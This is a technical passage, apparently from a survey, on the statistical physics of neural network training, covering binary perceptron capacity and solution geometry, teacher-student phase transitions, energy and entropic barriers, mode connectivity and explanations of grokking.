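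In experiments by Huang and colleagues, several algorithms, including versions of GRPO with a divergence penalty, improved for a while and then abruptly lost accuracy. A measure of the similarity between updates from different responses rose before the drop, which makes it a useful warning sign but does not establish that the loss of variety caused the drop. They also prove that divergence penalties can fail to prevent concentration, but the proof requires one strategy to earn sufficiently more reward than the next best, so it does not cover equally rewarded answers.

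Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four different methods for each training problem and penalises any method that grows faster than the others. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7 per cent on the 2026 AIME problems with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3 per cent with the best standard method. The prompts alone brought little or no improvement, which suggests that balancing the methods mattered more than prompting for them. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, concentration did not lead to the same collapse in accuracy. Huang and colleagues explain that their theory assumes a wide range of possible answers, and each GPQA question has only four.

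## A solved case: when the binary perceptron has one solution and when it has many

Physicists and mathematicians have worked out how many weight settings of the binary perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, fit the training data perfectly, and have partly worked out whether an algorithm can find one. Nobody can count the weight settings of a language model that earn the highest possible reward. A binary perceptron takes N input numbers, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Training means choosing the weights so that the network labels each of P examples correctly. The theory assumes random inputs and a very large N. The ratio α = P/N is the number of examples per weight.

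Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, describes two ways to assign the labels. In the first, a coin toss decides each label, so there is no rule to learn and the question is how many examples the network can memorise. In the second, the teacher–student setting, a second perceptron with random weights, the teacher, labels the examples for the network being trained, the student. The teacher's weights fit every example, so at least one solution always exists.

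### Counting the settings that make no errors

The energy is the number of misclassified examples, so a weight setting with no errors is a ground state, or solution. If a perceptron has N weights and Z solutions for a given dataset, its entropy per weight at zero temperature is (1/N) ln Z. Two binary perceptrons that differ in even one weight disagree on some inputs, so Z counts each behaviour only once, and the entropy over weights equals the behavioural entropy.

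With random labels, a rough estimate takes one line. There are 2ᴺ settings, and each labels a given example correctly with probability 1/2, so it gets all αN examples right with probability 2^(−αN). The average number of solutions is

2ᴺ × 2^(−αN) = 2^((1−α)N),

which gives an entropy of (1 − α) ln 2 per weight, or 0.35 nats at α = 0.5. This estimate reaches zero at α = 1, as if N weights could memorise N examples. The true capacity is about 0.833.

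A few datasets with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average far above the typical number. If one dataset in a million had a billion solutions and the rest had none, the average would be a thousand. The typical entropy is calculated from the average of ln Z, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the average Z, so (1 − α) ln 2 is only an upper bound. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the average number of solutions is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but a typical dataset has none.

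Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, traces the problem to the average of all the solution vectors for a dataset. The direction of this average varies at random from one dataset to the next, and datasets where it is atypical dominate the mean count. The symmetric binary perceptron, a variant of the model, avoids the problem by requiring the weighted sum for every example to lie between −κ√N and κ√N, for a chosen κ. Reversing the sign of every weight in a solution then gives another solution, so the average solution is exactly zero. At κ = 0.674 a random setting of the weights meets each condition with probability 1/2, as in the standard model, but here the simple count is correct and the capacity is 1.

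Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted the figure of 0.833 in 1989 with the replica method. The average of ln Z is hard to calculate directly, but the average of Zⁿ is easier when n is a whole number, because Zⁿ counts the solutions of n copies of the network that share a dataset. The method derives a formula for whole n, extends it to n near zero and uses the identity ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0. The extension may not be valid, so a replica result is a prediction until somebody proves it by other means.

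Proving the predicted capacity of the perceptron took more than three decades. Ding and Sun showed in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that the capacity is at least the predicted value, and Huang showed that it is no higher. Each proof assumed a condition on an explicit function that researchers had checked only with ordinary numerical calculations. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions with computer arithmetic that keeps strict bounds on rounding errors, which completed the proof and put the capacity at 0.8330786.

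### Why only the teacher remains

In the teacher–student setting, let R be the overlap between student and teacher, which is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half do. They disagree on a fraction arccos(R)/π of inputs. If a fraction d = (1 − R)/2 of the weights differ, the average number of solutions at that distance is exp(N s), where

s = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

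The first two terms count the students at that distance, and the last reduces the count to those that fit every example. Once α exceeds 1.448, s is negative for every R below 1, so no other student should fit. As with random labels, the average overstates the typical count, and the other solutions disappear at a smaller α.

In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula for this setting, which gives the transition at α ≈ 1.249. Exponentially many students fit all the examples below this value, while a typical solution above it agrees with the teacher on nearly every weight.

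A simple calculation rules out students that differ from the teacher in only a small fraction of their weights. Suppose there are 10,000 weights and 13,000 examples, so that α = 1.3. Changing one of the teacher's weights reverses its answer on about 0.64 per cent of inputs, or about 83 of the examples. The chance that it reverses none of them is about 10⁻³⁶, so almost certainly none of the 10,000 students that differ in one weight is a solution. The number of errors grows as the square root of the number of changed weights, so 100 changes cause about 830 errors. There are more ways to choose 100 weights than one, but not enough to offset the much lower chance that each of these students makes no errors.

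### One solution that search does not reach

The same figures show why the teacher is hard to find. A local search changes a few weights at a time and mostly keeps the changes that reduce the number of errors. It might reach a student that makes 50 errors but differs from the teacher in thousands of weights. A student with only one wrong weight typically makes 83 errors, so a low error count is a poor sign of being near the teacher. The number of local minima, settings that no small change improves, grows exponentially with N. For random labels, *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (Huang and Kabashima, 2014) describes such minima as far more numerous than the solutions and very likely to trap a local search.

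Barbier and colleagues calculated exactly where one powerful method, generalized approximate message passing (GAMP), fails. GAMP estimates how likely each weight is to be +1 and repeatedly revises all the estimates to fit the examples. Its performance on very large problems follows a known formula, which shows that GAMP identifies the teacher only when α is above about 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data determine every weight, but GAMP stops at a student that still makes many mistakes on new inputs. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that does better in this range and tend to think none exists, but this is unproved.

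The jump to the teacher resembles a liquid freezing into a crystal. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) finds that the poorly generalising state remains metastable up to α ≈ 1.492, well past the point where the teacher becomes the equilibrium state, just as a liquid can be cooled below its freezing point without crystallising. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* also reports hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on where the system started. At α = 1.3, a search started at the teacher would stay there, while one started at random would not reach it.

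Local search may fail over a wider range of α than message passing does. Barbier and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which argued that metastable states persist at least to α ≈ 1.628 and speculated that methods based on random sampling would fail up to that point. If so, between about 1.49 and 1.63 the teacher would be the only solution, and it would be easy to find by message passing but not by sampling.

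### Isolated solutions and rare dense clusters

With random labels, there are many solutions at every α below capacity, but almost all of them are isolated, so their number doesn't necessarily make search easy. They are isolated for much the same reason that the teacher has no close neighbours. Every example involves every weight, so changing even one weight tends to make the network misclassify some of the examples it only just gets right. Huang and Kabashima used the replica method to count the solutions at each distance from a typical one. They found none until a fixed fraction of the weights had changed, and this minimum fraction grew with α.

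Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that almost all solutions are isolated at every positive α. As N grows, the share of solutions that have another solution differing in at most a small fixed fraction of the weights shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c√N), for some positive constant c. Earlier proofs covered only the symmetric model. They planted a solution, much like a teacher, and relied on it resembling a typical solution, but this resemblance fails in the standard model. Gong and Li avoided the comparison by letting the number of examples vary at random, which makes the effects of different kinds of example independent.

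Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that an efficient algorithm finds a solution for α below 0.005, so Huang and Kabashima were too pessimistic when they later concluded from the isolation that finding one takes exponential time at any fixed α. Li, Schramm and Zhou have since raised the proven range to 0.1, and experimental methods work at higher values.

Physicists explain this success by rare, dense clusters of solutions. They detect these clusters using local entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions within a given distance of a chosen setting, divided by N. It is zero at short distances around an isolated solution but positive inside a dense cluster. Suppose a network has e³⁰⁰ isolated solutions and a cluster of e²⁰⁰. A solution drawn uniformly at random would be in the cluster about once in e¹⁰⁰ draws. A search that moves by small steps could be far more likely to end there,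 in which case counting solutions would predict the wrong outcome.

Abbe, Li and Sly proved that, for small α, a cluster of solutions extends across almost the whole space of settings and an algorithm can find it. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. They proved that if such an algorithm finds solutions with probability approaching 1, it almost never finds an isolated one. The proof starts from an isolated solution and changes the data slightly. A stable algorithm's output must stay nearby, so that neighbourhood would have to contain exactly one solution after the change, which the proof shows cannot happen reliably. Even a stable algorithm designed to find isolated solutions succeeds at most about 84 per cent of the time. *Online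 Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) addresses algorithms that must commit to choices as the data arrive.

If search depends on dense clusters, it should fail when they break up. In replica calculations at low α, the local entropy around the best centres rises steadily with distance. This pattern fails at a threshold, which *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025) treats as a sign that the clusters are breaking up. The threshold is usually estimated at α of about 0.77 for random labels and 1.1 in the teacher–student setting, and both values are conjectures about where efficient search ends. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) gives a broadly consistent range for the teacher–student setting, where heuristic algorithms work except when α is between about 1.0 and 1.5.

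Computer scientists often use a different criterion, the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if no two solutions have an overlap within some intermediate range, even when the solutions belong to two related versions of the dataset. If one dataset were gradually changed into an unrelated one, a stable algorithm's output would also change gradually. Its overlap with the original output would fall from 1 to a low value, and would have to pass through the range that no pair of solutions can have. The isolation of typical solutions does not establish the property, because rare solutions might still fill the gap. Neither isolation nor the overlap gap property rules out every algorithm. Gong and Li point to random systems of parity equations, where Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, succeeds even though the solutions are frozen.

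### Paths between solutions

In *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, Barbier (2026) looks for the accessible solutions directly by counting chains of them. Each solution in a chain must have an overlap m close to 1 with the next, so an isolated solution cannot belong to one. If m = 0.99, neighbouring solutions differ in 0.5 per cent of their weights. In the simplest kind of chain, the overlap with the first solution is multiplied by m at each step, so it falls to 0.5 after about 69 steps.

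Earlier work had assumed this simplest geometry. Barbier relaxed it for the symmetric model and found that connected solutions exist only below a critical α, which depends on κ. Below that value, according to the paper, local algorithms can reach the connected solutions efficiently. As the task becomes harder, these solutions lie closer together and satisfy the conditions by a wider margin.

This account is more specific than local entropy, because one region could contain many solutions that small steps don't connect. But the calculation relies on approximations and concerns the symmetric model, so it does not prove the 0.77 threshold for the standard model. Barbier also notes that barriers around a connected region can keep a search that starts at random from entering it, and that standard sampling methods move poorly even within some dense regions.

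### One or many optima, easy or hard search

The number of solutions and the difficulty of finding one vary separately, and the perceptron provides an example of every combination.

| | Efficient search works | No known efficient search |
|---|---|---|
| **Many solutions** | Random labels, α below about 0.77; teacher–student, α below about 1.1 | Random labels, α from 0.77 to 0.833; teacher–student, α from 1.1 to 1.25 |
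| **One solution** | Teacher–student, α above about 1.49 | Teacher–student, α from 1.25 to 1.49 |

The boundaries at 0.833 and 1.25 are proven. The limit of 1.49 is established for GAMP, but a better algorithm could have a lower one. The boundaries at 0.77 and 1.1 come from replica calculations and experiments. For random labels, efficient search is proven to work only up to 0.1.

When a student with 1,000 weights trains on 900 examples, separate runs can each reach zero errors and still disagree on new inputs. Further training on those examples gives no reason to prefer one run over another, so the objective has residual entropy. With 1,350 examples, the objective has no residual entropy, but runs that start at random stop in different places with errors remaining. Their disagreement is frozen disorder, like that of ordinary ice. With 1,200 examples, both causes are present, because many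 solutions exist and search stops short of all of them. With 1,600 examples, message passing recovers the teacher, so it takes more data to make the solution easy to find than to make it unique.

The range just below 1.25 also shows that predicting well doesn't require finding a solution. In that range, GAMP's predictions on new inputs are as accurate as the data allow, because it in effect averages over all the students that fit. It can do this without producing any single set of ±1 weights that fits every example.

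### Continuous weights and larger networks

Much of this difficulty comes from restricting the weights to two values. In the spherical perceptron, the weights can be any real numbers whose squares add up to N. Each example restricts the weights to half of a sphere, and the solutions form the region where all these halves overlap. Malatesta explains that this region is convex, so a search can move between any two solutions without making an error. The spherical perceptron can memorise about 2N random labels. As α approaches that capacity, the region shrinks to a point, but Huang, Wong and Kabashima (2013) note in *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* that the last solutions of the binary model are still far apart.

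In the teacher–student setting, the spherical student approaches the teacher smoothly as examples accumulate, with no sudden jump and no range where the answer is unique but hidden. At any finite α, a small region of students still fits, so more data reduces the ambiguity but never completely removes it. Continuous weights do not guarantee this smoothness. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) describes a model with continuous weights whose output rises and falls repeatedly as the weighted sum grows. In that model, the sudden jump returns, along with a range where message passing stays in the poor state. Requiring a negative margin, which tolerates small errors, also makes the spherical problem non-convex, and its solutions can split into separate regions.

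*Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2022) studies binary networks with many more weights than the rule they have to learn. A teacher with D weights labels the examples. The student sees only a random transformation of each input into N features and has one ±1 weight per feature. As N grows with the data fixed, solutions first appear at one threshold, and nearly all are isolated. Dense regions of solutions appear only at a second, larger N. Increasing N further expands these regions, but the overwhelming majority of solutions remain isolated and predict new labels less well than those in the dense regions.

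The thresholds come from the replica method. Experiments support the claim that only the second threshold matters for training. With D = 201 and about 600 examples, the researchers tried four algorithms, including gradient descent adapted to binary weights. None found a solution before the network was large enough for dense regions to appear.

That dataset has three examples for every weight of the teacher. A binary student trained on the original inputs would have only one solution, and message passing could find it. The larger student, trained on transformed versions of the same examples, has exponentially many solutions. The ambiguity a dataset leaves therefore depends on the network trained on it as well as on the number of examples.

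## What keeps a network in one of several equally good solutions

The binary perceptron shows that a search can stop at a setting that still makes errors. Larger networks with continuous weights usually fit their training data, and different runs often reach nearly the same low loss with different weights. A run that reaches one of these solutions rarely moves to another, even if training continues. This may be because the loss rises on every route out. There may also be a route where the loss stays low, but it is so narrow that noise pushes the network back. Or nothing may block the way, and the network may move too slowly for anyone to notice.

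As with ice, removing the obstacle would show whether the disorder was frozen in. Suppose half of all runs end at solution A and half at solution B. If B has a slightly lower loss, nearly all runs that could move freely would end at B once the noise was low enough. If A and B have exactly the same loss and are equally wide, each run would move back and forth between them, and about half the runs would still be at each solution at any moment.

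### Energy barriers

Chemists describe escape over an energy barrier with the Arrhenius law,

τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T).

Here τ is the average waiting time, ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature in units of energy and τ₀ is roughly the time between attempts. The exponential comes from the equilibrium formula for the probability of being at a height ΔE above the bottom of the valley. If the barrier is ten times the temperature and the system escapes in one second on average, halving the temperature raises the average wait to about six hours.

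To apply the law to training, researchers usually replace the temperature with the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on a network with 170 parameters. It has three layers of weights and is linear, so the layers together amount to one matrix. The data contain two features, or patterns linking inputs to outputs, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. The loss includes a penalty on the squares of the weights. If a feature has strength s and the network has learned it with strength λ, that feature contributes

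½(λ − s)² + (3/2) c λ^(2/3),

where c sets the size of the penalty. The power 2/3 arises because each of the three layers supplies a factor of λ^(1/3), which the penalty squares. Near λ = 0 the penalty rises more steeply than the error falls, so a network that starts to learn the feature at first increases its loss. This creates the barrier.

The network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data) when it started from random weights. Ersoy and Wiesner trained other networks under a heavier penalty until they had only the stronger feature, and then reduced the penalty. These networks kept only that feature for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second. Networks that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both.

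The researchers then measured the escape time at five learning rates, averaging over 50 seeds at each. The logarithm of the time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the Arrhenius law predicts. The slope implied a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but they calculated a barrier of only 0.003 for the lowest path out of the trap.

Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this fiftyfold gap to the curvature of the loss in the other 169 directions. But in the formula they use, curvature multiplies the escape time by a factor that doesn't depend on temperature, so it would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The temperature scale is a more likely cause. They estimated it from the trace of the gradient covariance, which adds up the noise in every direction, whereas escape depends on the noise along the escape path. Overestimating the temperature would inflate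 the estimated barrier by the same factor.

The figure of 0.003 is also doubtful. At the penalty used, c = 0.32, the formula above gives a barrier of about 0.03 for the weaker feature. It also gives the trapped state a slightly lower total loss than the state the network escaped to, since the two losses would be equal at c ≈ 0.29. The long wait was measured, so these doubts don't affect it, but the state the network eventually reached may not have been the ground state.

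The straight line's R² of 0.991 is also weaker evidence against other laws than it seems. If the escape time were any power of the learning rate, the same plot would still have an R² of about 0.91 at these five values. The data favour an exponential, but there are only five points.

### Why gradient noise is not heat

The Arrhenius law assumes thermal noise, which consists of many small independent kicks of the same typical strength everywhere. The noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, is uneven between directions and depends on the current weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that simple thermal relaxation is generally a poor description of training. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) adds that the thermal picture relies on a stationary regime, in which the statistics of the weights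 have stopped changing.

The noise's dependence on the weights matters most for solutions that fit the data perfectly. With a squared-error loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the error on that example. If every error is zero, every batch gives a zero gradient and the noise vanishes. A network at such a solution will stay there however low the surrounding barriers are. Ersoy and Wiesner's networks could not reach zero error, because the data were random and the penalty limited the weights, so their noise persisted. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), which studies language models, reports that raising the learning rate gave no net help in crossing barriers, partly because the noise shrinks where the gradients are small.

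Occasional very large kicks would change how the waiting time depends on the barrier. Suppose the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a kick larger than r falls only as r^(−α). *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) notes that a network can then escape in a single jump. The waiting time grows as w^α, where w is the width of the barrier, and does not depend on its height. With α = 1.5, doubling the width makes the wait 2.8 times as long. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) compares heavy-tailed and Gaussian noise in a simulated landscape with two valleys. Heavy-tailed noise with α = 1.5 produced repeated jumps between the valleys, while Gaussian noise produced none in the same number of steps.

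### Entropic barriers

Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found in 2018 that curved paths of low, nearly constant loss connect separately trained image classifiers. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is one of the trained solutions. The loss usually rises steeply along the straight line between two such solutions. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) stresses the difference between these findings, because high loss on the straight line does not establish an energy barrier if a curve goes around the high-loss region. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that one of the paths in Garipov et al. joined networks that were not independent, since both had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

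If a flat path leads away from a solution, one would expect noise to carry the network along it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain why this rarely happens. Let y be the position along the path and x the displacement to one side, with the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x².

The loss is zero all along the bottom, where x = 0. The curvature g(y) describes how steep the walls are, so a large g means a narrow passage. If thermal noise keeps x in equilibrium, the probability of being at (x, y) is proportional to exp(−g(y)x²/2T). Adding up over all x gives the probability of each position along the path:

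P(y) ∝ ∫ exp(−g(y)x²/2T) dx = √(2πT/g(y)).

This has the form exp(−V_eff/T) if, apart from a constant,

V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y).

The network therefore moves as if the narrow parts of the path were uphill. The force along the path is −(T/2) g′(y)/g(y), where g′ is the rate at which the curvature changes. It arises because noise keeps pushing the network up the walls, and where the passage narrows, the walls slope slightly back towards the wider part. Physicists call such a force entropic, since it comes from the amount of room at each position and disappears without noise. (Di Carlo and colleagues omit the factor of ½ and give T ln g(y), which doubles the force but does not change its direction.)

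A change in curvature along one sideways direction has little effect. If the curvature quadruples in the middle of the path, the network is half as likely to be at a given point there as at one near the end. But a large network has many such directions, and their effects multiply. If the curvature doubles in each of 100 directions, the probability falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

The factor of 10¹⁵ for the entropic barrier does not depend on temperature. Halving the temperature only slows movement along the path, roughly by half. For an energy barrier, halving the temperature squares the factor exp(ΔE/T). The effect of noise on the waiting time could therefore distinguish the two kinds of barrier, at least where the noise is close to thermal.

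Di Carlo and colleagues looked for entropic barriers in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They joined pairs of solutions by a chain of intermediate networks, linked as if by springs, and adjusted the chain to lower the loss along it. The resulting paths had no loss barrier, and the loss inside them was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends.

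They then restarted training from points along one of these paths. Ordinary SGD left the path, so they moved the network back to the nearest point on it after every 15 steps. Under this constraint, the networks returned to the nearer end, even though the loss was slightly higher there. They returned faster with smaller batches, and also with higher learning rates, even after the researchers accounted for the longer steps at those rates. Both results are expected of a force produced by noise.

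The experiment measured the push along the path directly, so its result does not depend on the thermal formula. That formula changes for gradient noise, which is often stronger in steeper directions, both in theory and in experiments. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, say 2σg(y), the network's sideways spread is σ everywhere instead of shrinking in narrow places. The average force is then −½σg′(y), and the effective potential is ½σg(y) instead of (T/2) ln g(y). The push still points towards the wide parts, but it is now stronger where the walls are steep.

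Gradient noise can also keep the weights from reaching equilibrium. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes steady states in which the weights keep circulating around a solution. An effective potential alone cannot describe this motion, so the factor of 10¹⁵ only illustrates how fast the effect can grow.

The experiments don't show how long an unconstrained network would take to cross such a barrier, because the networks trained without the constraint did not stay on the path. A wider route may also exist, since the path-finding method selected paths for low loss, regardless of curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of paths could bias the result, but they found a similar rise in curvature on straight low-loss lines between related networks.

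### How early a run commits to a solution

To make those related networks, researchers train one network for a while, copy it, and finish training each copy with the data in a different order. The copies are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced this test. To end up linearly connected, the copies had to share about the first 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and about the first 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50. Random choices after that point still affected the weights, but the copies stayed within one connected region.

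The copies might separate because noise drives them over barriers, or because they start on a slope that divides into several valleys. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, distinguished these possibilities by training two copies of a ResNet-20 on the same data in the same order, with a small change to one copy's weights as the only difference. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to leave a large loss barrier on the straight line between the finished networks. The same small changes had much less effect when made after 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights left any barrier. Ordinary training steps therefore amplify a tiny early difference enough to separate two runs, so random noise is not needed.

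Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other, which would have removed the barrier if the copies differed only in the order of those units, but it didn't help. They conclude that the copies probably compute different functions, although a better matching method might have found a suitable order. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value, made the early phase less sensitive, as did larger batches and a wider, shallower network. No combination they tried removed the sensitivity at the start.

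*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the dominant directions of the weight matrices are part of what the network settles so early. Random changes to the parts of the matrices that would later become dominant destroyed the linear connection between the finished networks, even when the changes were made long before those parts had converged. The finished networks also no longer shared the same dominant directions.

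Reward models and policies usually start from a pretrained language model, so much of this early commitment has already happened. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models agreed more often when they shared a pretraining seed. But shared pretraining does not always make later training more predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, from three stages of its pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the model with the most pretraining. They saw a similar trend when they trained OLMo, an openly released language model, on mathematics problems.

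Another way to find when a run settles into one solution is to remove the noise partway through. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They copied the network at many points during a run and trained each copy further on all the examples at once. This removed the batch noise, so each copy sank to the bottom of whichever valley of the loss it was in. They then compared which test images the copies got wrong. Copies taken early made different mistakes, which showed that the run was still moving between valleys, but copies taken after a certain time all made similar mistakes.

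This freezing happened while the learning rate and batch size stayed the same, and in most settings by the time the network classified every training example correctly. In the researchers' model, the valleys become flatter as training proceeds, which weakens the noise, while the barriers between them grow. The weakening noise acts like a falling temperature, but it results from training itself, whereas a physicist cools a liquid by cooling its surroundings. Stronger noise delayed the freezing, as a higher temperature would.

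Energy barriers and entropic barriers may also matter at different times. When Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the copying experiment, the rise in loss between the finished copies disappeared at an earlier copying time than the rise in curvature. They infer that entropic forces matter more late in training. However, they measured each rise as the ratio of the largest to the smallest value along the line, and these ratios do not measure force in common units, so the result does not show which force is stronger.

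### Grokking

Some networks do leave their first solution after long training. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported this in transformers, the networks behind current language models, trained on modular arithmetic. In addition modulo 67, for example, 40 + 50 gives 23, the remainder after dividing 90 by 67. The network trains on some of the possible sums and soon gets them all right, but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. This late generalisation is called grokking. The memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data, so the delay might come from a barrier between them or from slow movement without a barrier.

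Rubin and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. In their account, memorising and generalising are separate minima of the free energy (the energy minus the temperature times the entropy), and the network has to cross the barrier between them. Ersoy and Wiesner propose a specific kind of barrier, the extra loss a network incurs when it begins to learn a new feature. Zhang, Shang and colleagues argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) that there is no barrier. In their view, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network resembles a liquid cooled into a glass, which then relaxes slowly.

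| Account | What separates the two states | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | A free-energy barrier | Near the transition, some runs memorise and others generalise, with few in between |
| Escape from a metastable state | Higher loss on the way out | The delay grows exponentially as the noise weakens, and without noise there is no escape |
| Glassy relaxation | No barrier, only slow movement | Movement slows after memorisation, and random disturbances shorten the delay |

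Zhang and colleagues looked for a barrier between memorising and generalising states in a one-layer transformer, with half of the table as training data. They mapped entropy against training loss and test accuracy, as in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. For the two tasks that showed grokking, x + y and x² + y modulo 67, they found no dip in entropy between the two states, and moving between them did not require the training loss to rise. At low training loss, the generalising networks occupied by far the larger volume. On a third task, which the network never learned to generalise, the networks that occupied the largest volume did not generalise.

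However, a map with only two coordinates could hide a barrier. Two groups of networks may have similar test accuracies but be far apart in weight space, separated by a region of high loss or connected only by a narrow passage. The result rules out a bottleneck that shows up in test accuracy, the kind one would expect if test accuracy tracked the transition well.

Zhang and colleagues also removed most of the delay between memorisation and generalisation in two ways. When they held the overall size of the weights fixed, the network stayed close to the state of highest entropy as its loss fell. When they used an optimiser they had designed to explore high-entropy regions, the network generalised in about 2,000 steps. It took about as long with the standard optimiser, but it first went through a long period of memorisation, which the new optimiser almost eliminated.

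Measurements of how the weights move give stronger evidence against escape driven by noise. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of transformer on all its training examples at every step, so there was no batch noise, and it still grokked. To measure the movement, they added random changes too small to affect training performance. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to about 0.01 during the first hundred epochs, and kept falling. Copies of the network made later in training separated much less, which physicists call ageing and regard as typical of glass. Randomly swapping 1 per cent of the weights within a layer whenever the movement became too straight substantially shortened the delay before grokking.

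The weights moved slowly along an almost straight path during memorisation, which does not fit the glass comparison so well, because a molecule in a glass mostly rattles inside a cage of neighbours. Chan and colleagues interpret the straight path as confinement to a channel, but it could equally be a slow drift under weight decay, the standard method of shrinking the weights during training.

Waiting times are also evidence against a single random escape. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks with different seeds on 40 per cent of an addition table modulo 113. Each run ended once the network had kept a test accuracy of at least 99 per cent for 1,000 epochs. The first ended after 4,372 epochs and the last after 26,838, with an average of 11,525. If escape were equally likely at every moment, some networks should have succeeded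 much sooner. With that average, the chance that all 16 would take as long as they did to reach 99 per cent accuracy is below 1 per cent. A slower process common to all the runs probably explains part of the delay. The study's main test, which compared weights between runs, was inconclusive because of a fault in how it matched hidden units, but this does not affect the waiting times.

Opus and Lu also cite a fit by Kataria to 384 training configurations, in which the delay is proportional to the learning rate to the power −0.50. On this fit, halving the learning rate would lengthen the delay by 41 per cent. Under the Arrhenius law, it would multiply the delay by about 22,000 if the barrier were initially ten times the temperature. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, but an effect close to the size of the Arrhenius prediction would be hard to miss.

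Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced a grokking curve with their linear network, trained on only 25 examples. Its test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply. But they had first placed the network in the trap, and in their main experiment a network with random initial weights avoided it. Their result shows that a barrier can produce such a curve, but not that a transformer learning arithmetic encounters one. They also suggest that "grokking" may cover several different phenomena.

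Whether a phase transition occurs is partly a separate question from how long a network stays in one solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which solution is statistically preferred from when training moves to it. If the preferred solution changed sharply as the dataset grew, we could infer little from that about the delay before training moves to it at any fixed amount of data.

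*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a change. They trained transformers on addition modulo p for many primes p, treating p as the size of the system, and measured how concentrated the final network's internal activity was in a few patterns. As p increased, the change became sharper and stayed near the point where about 40 per cent of the addition table was used as training data. The variation between seeds kept growing with p, which favours a true transition over a gradual change. At the largest sizes, one statistic behaved as it would at a first-order transition, but the runs did not divide into two groups, so Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

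### The learning rate as a cooling schedule

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss falls when they do. If the learning rate acts as a temperature, its schedule sets the cooling rate, and lowering the learning rate slowly should leave less frozen disorder. The falling loss is poor evidence for this, because the loss would also fall in a single valley with no barriers.

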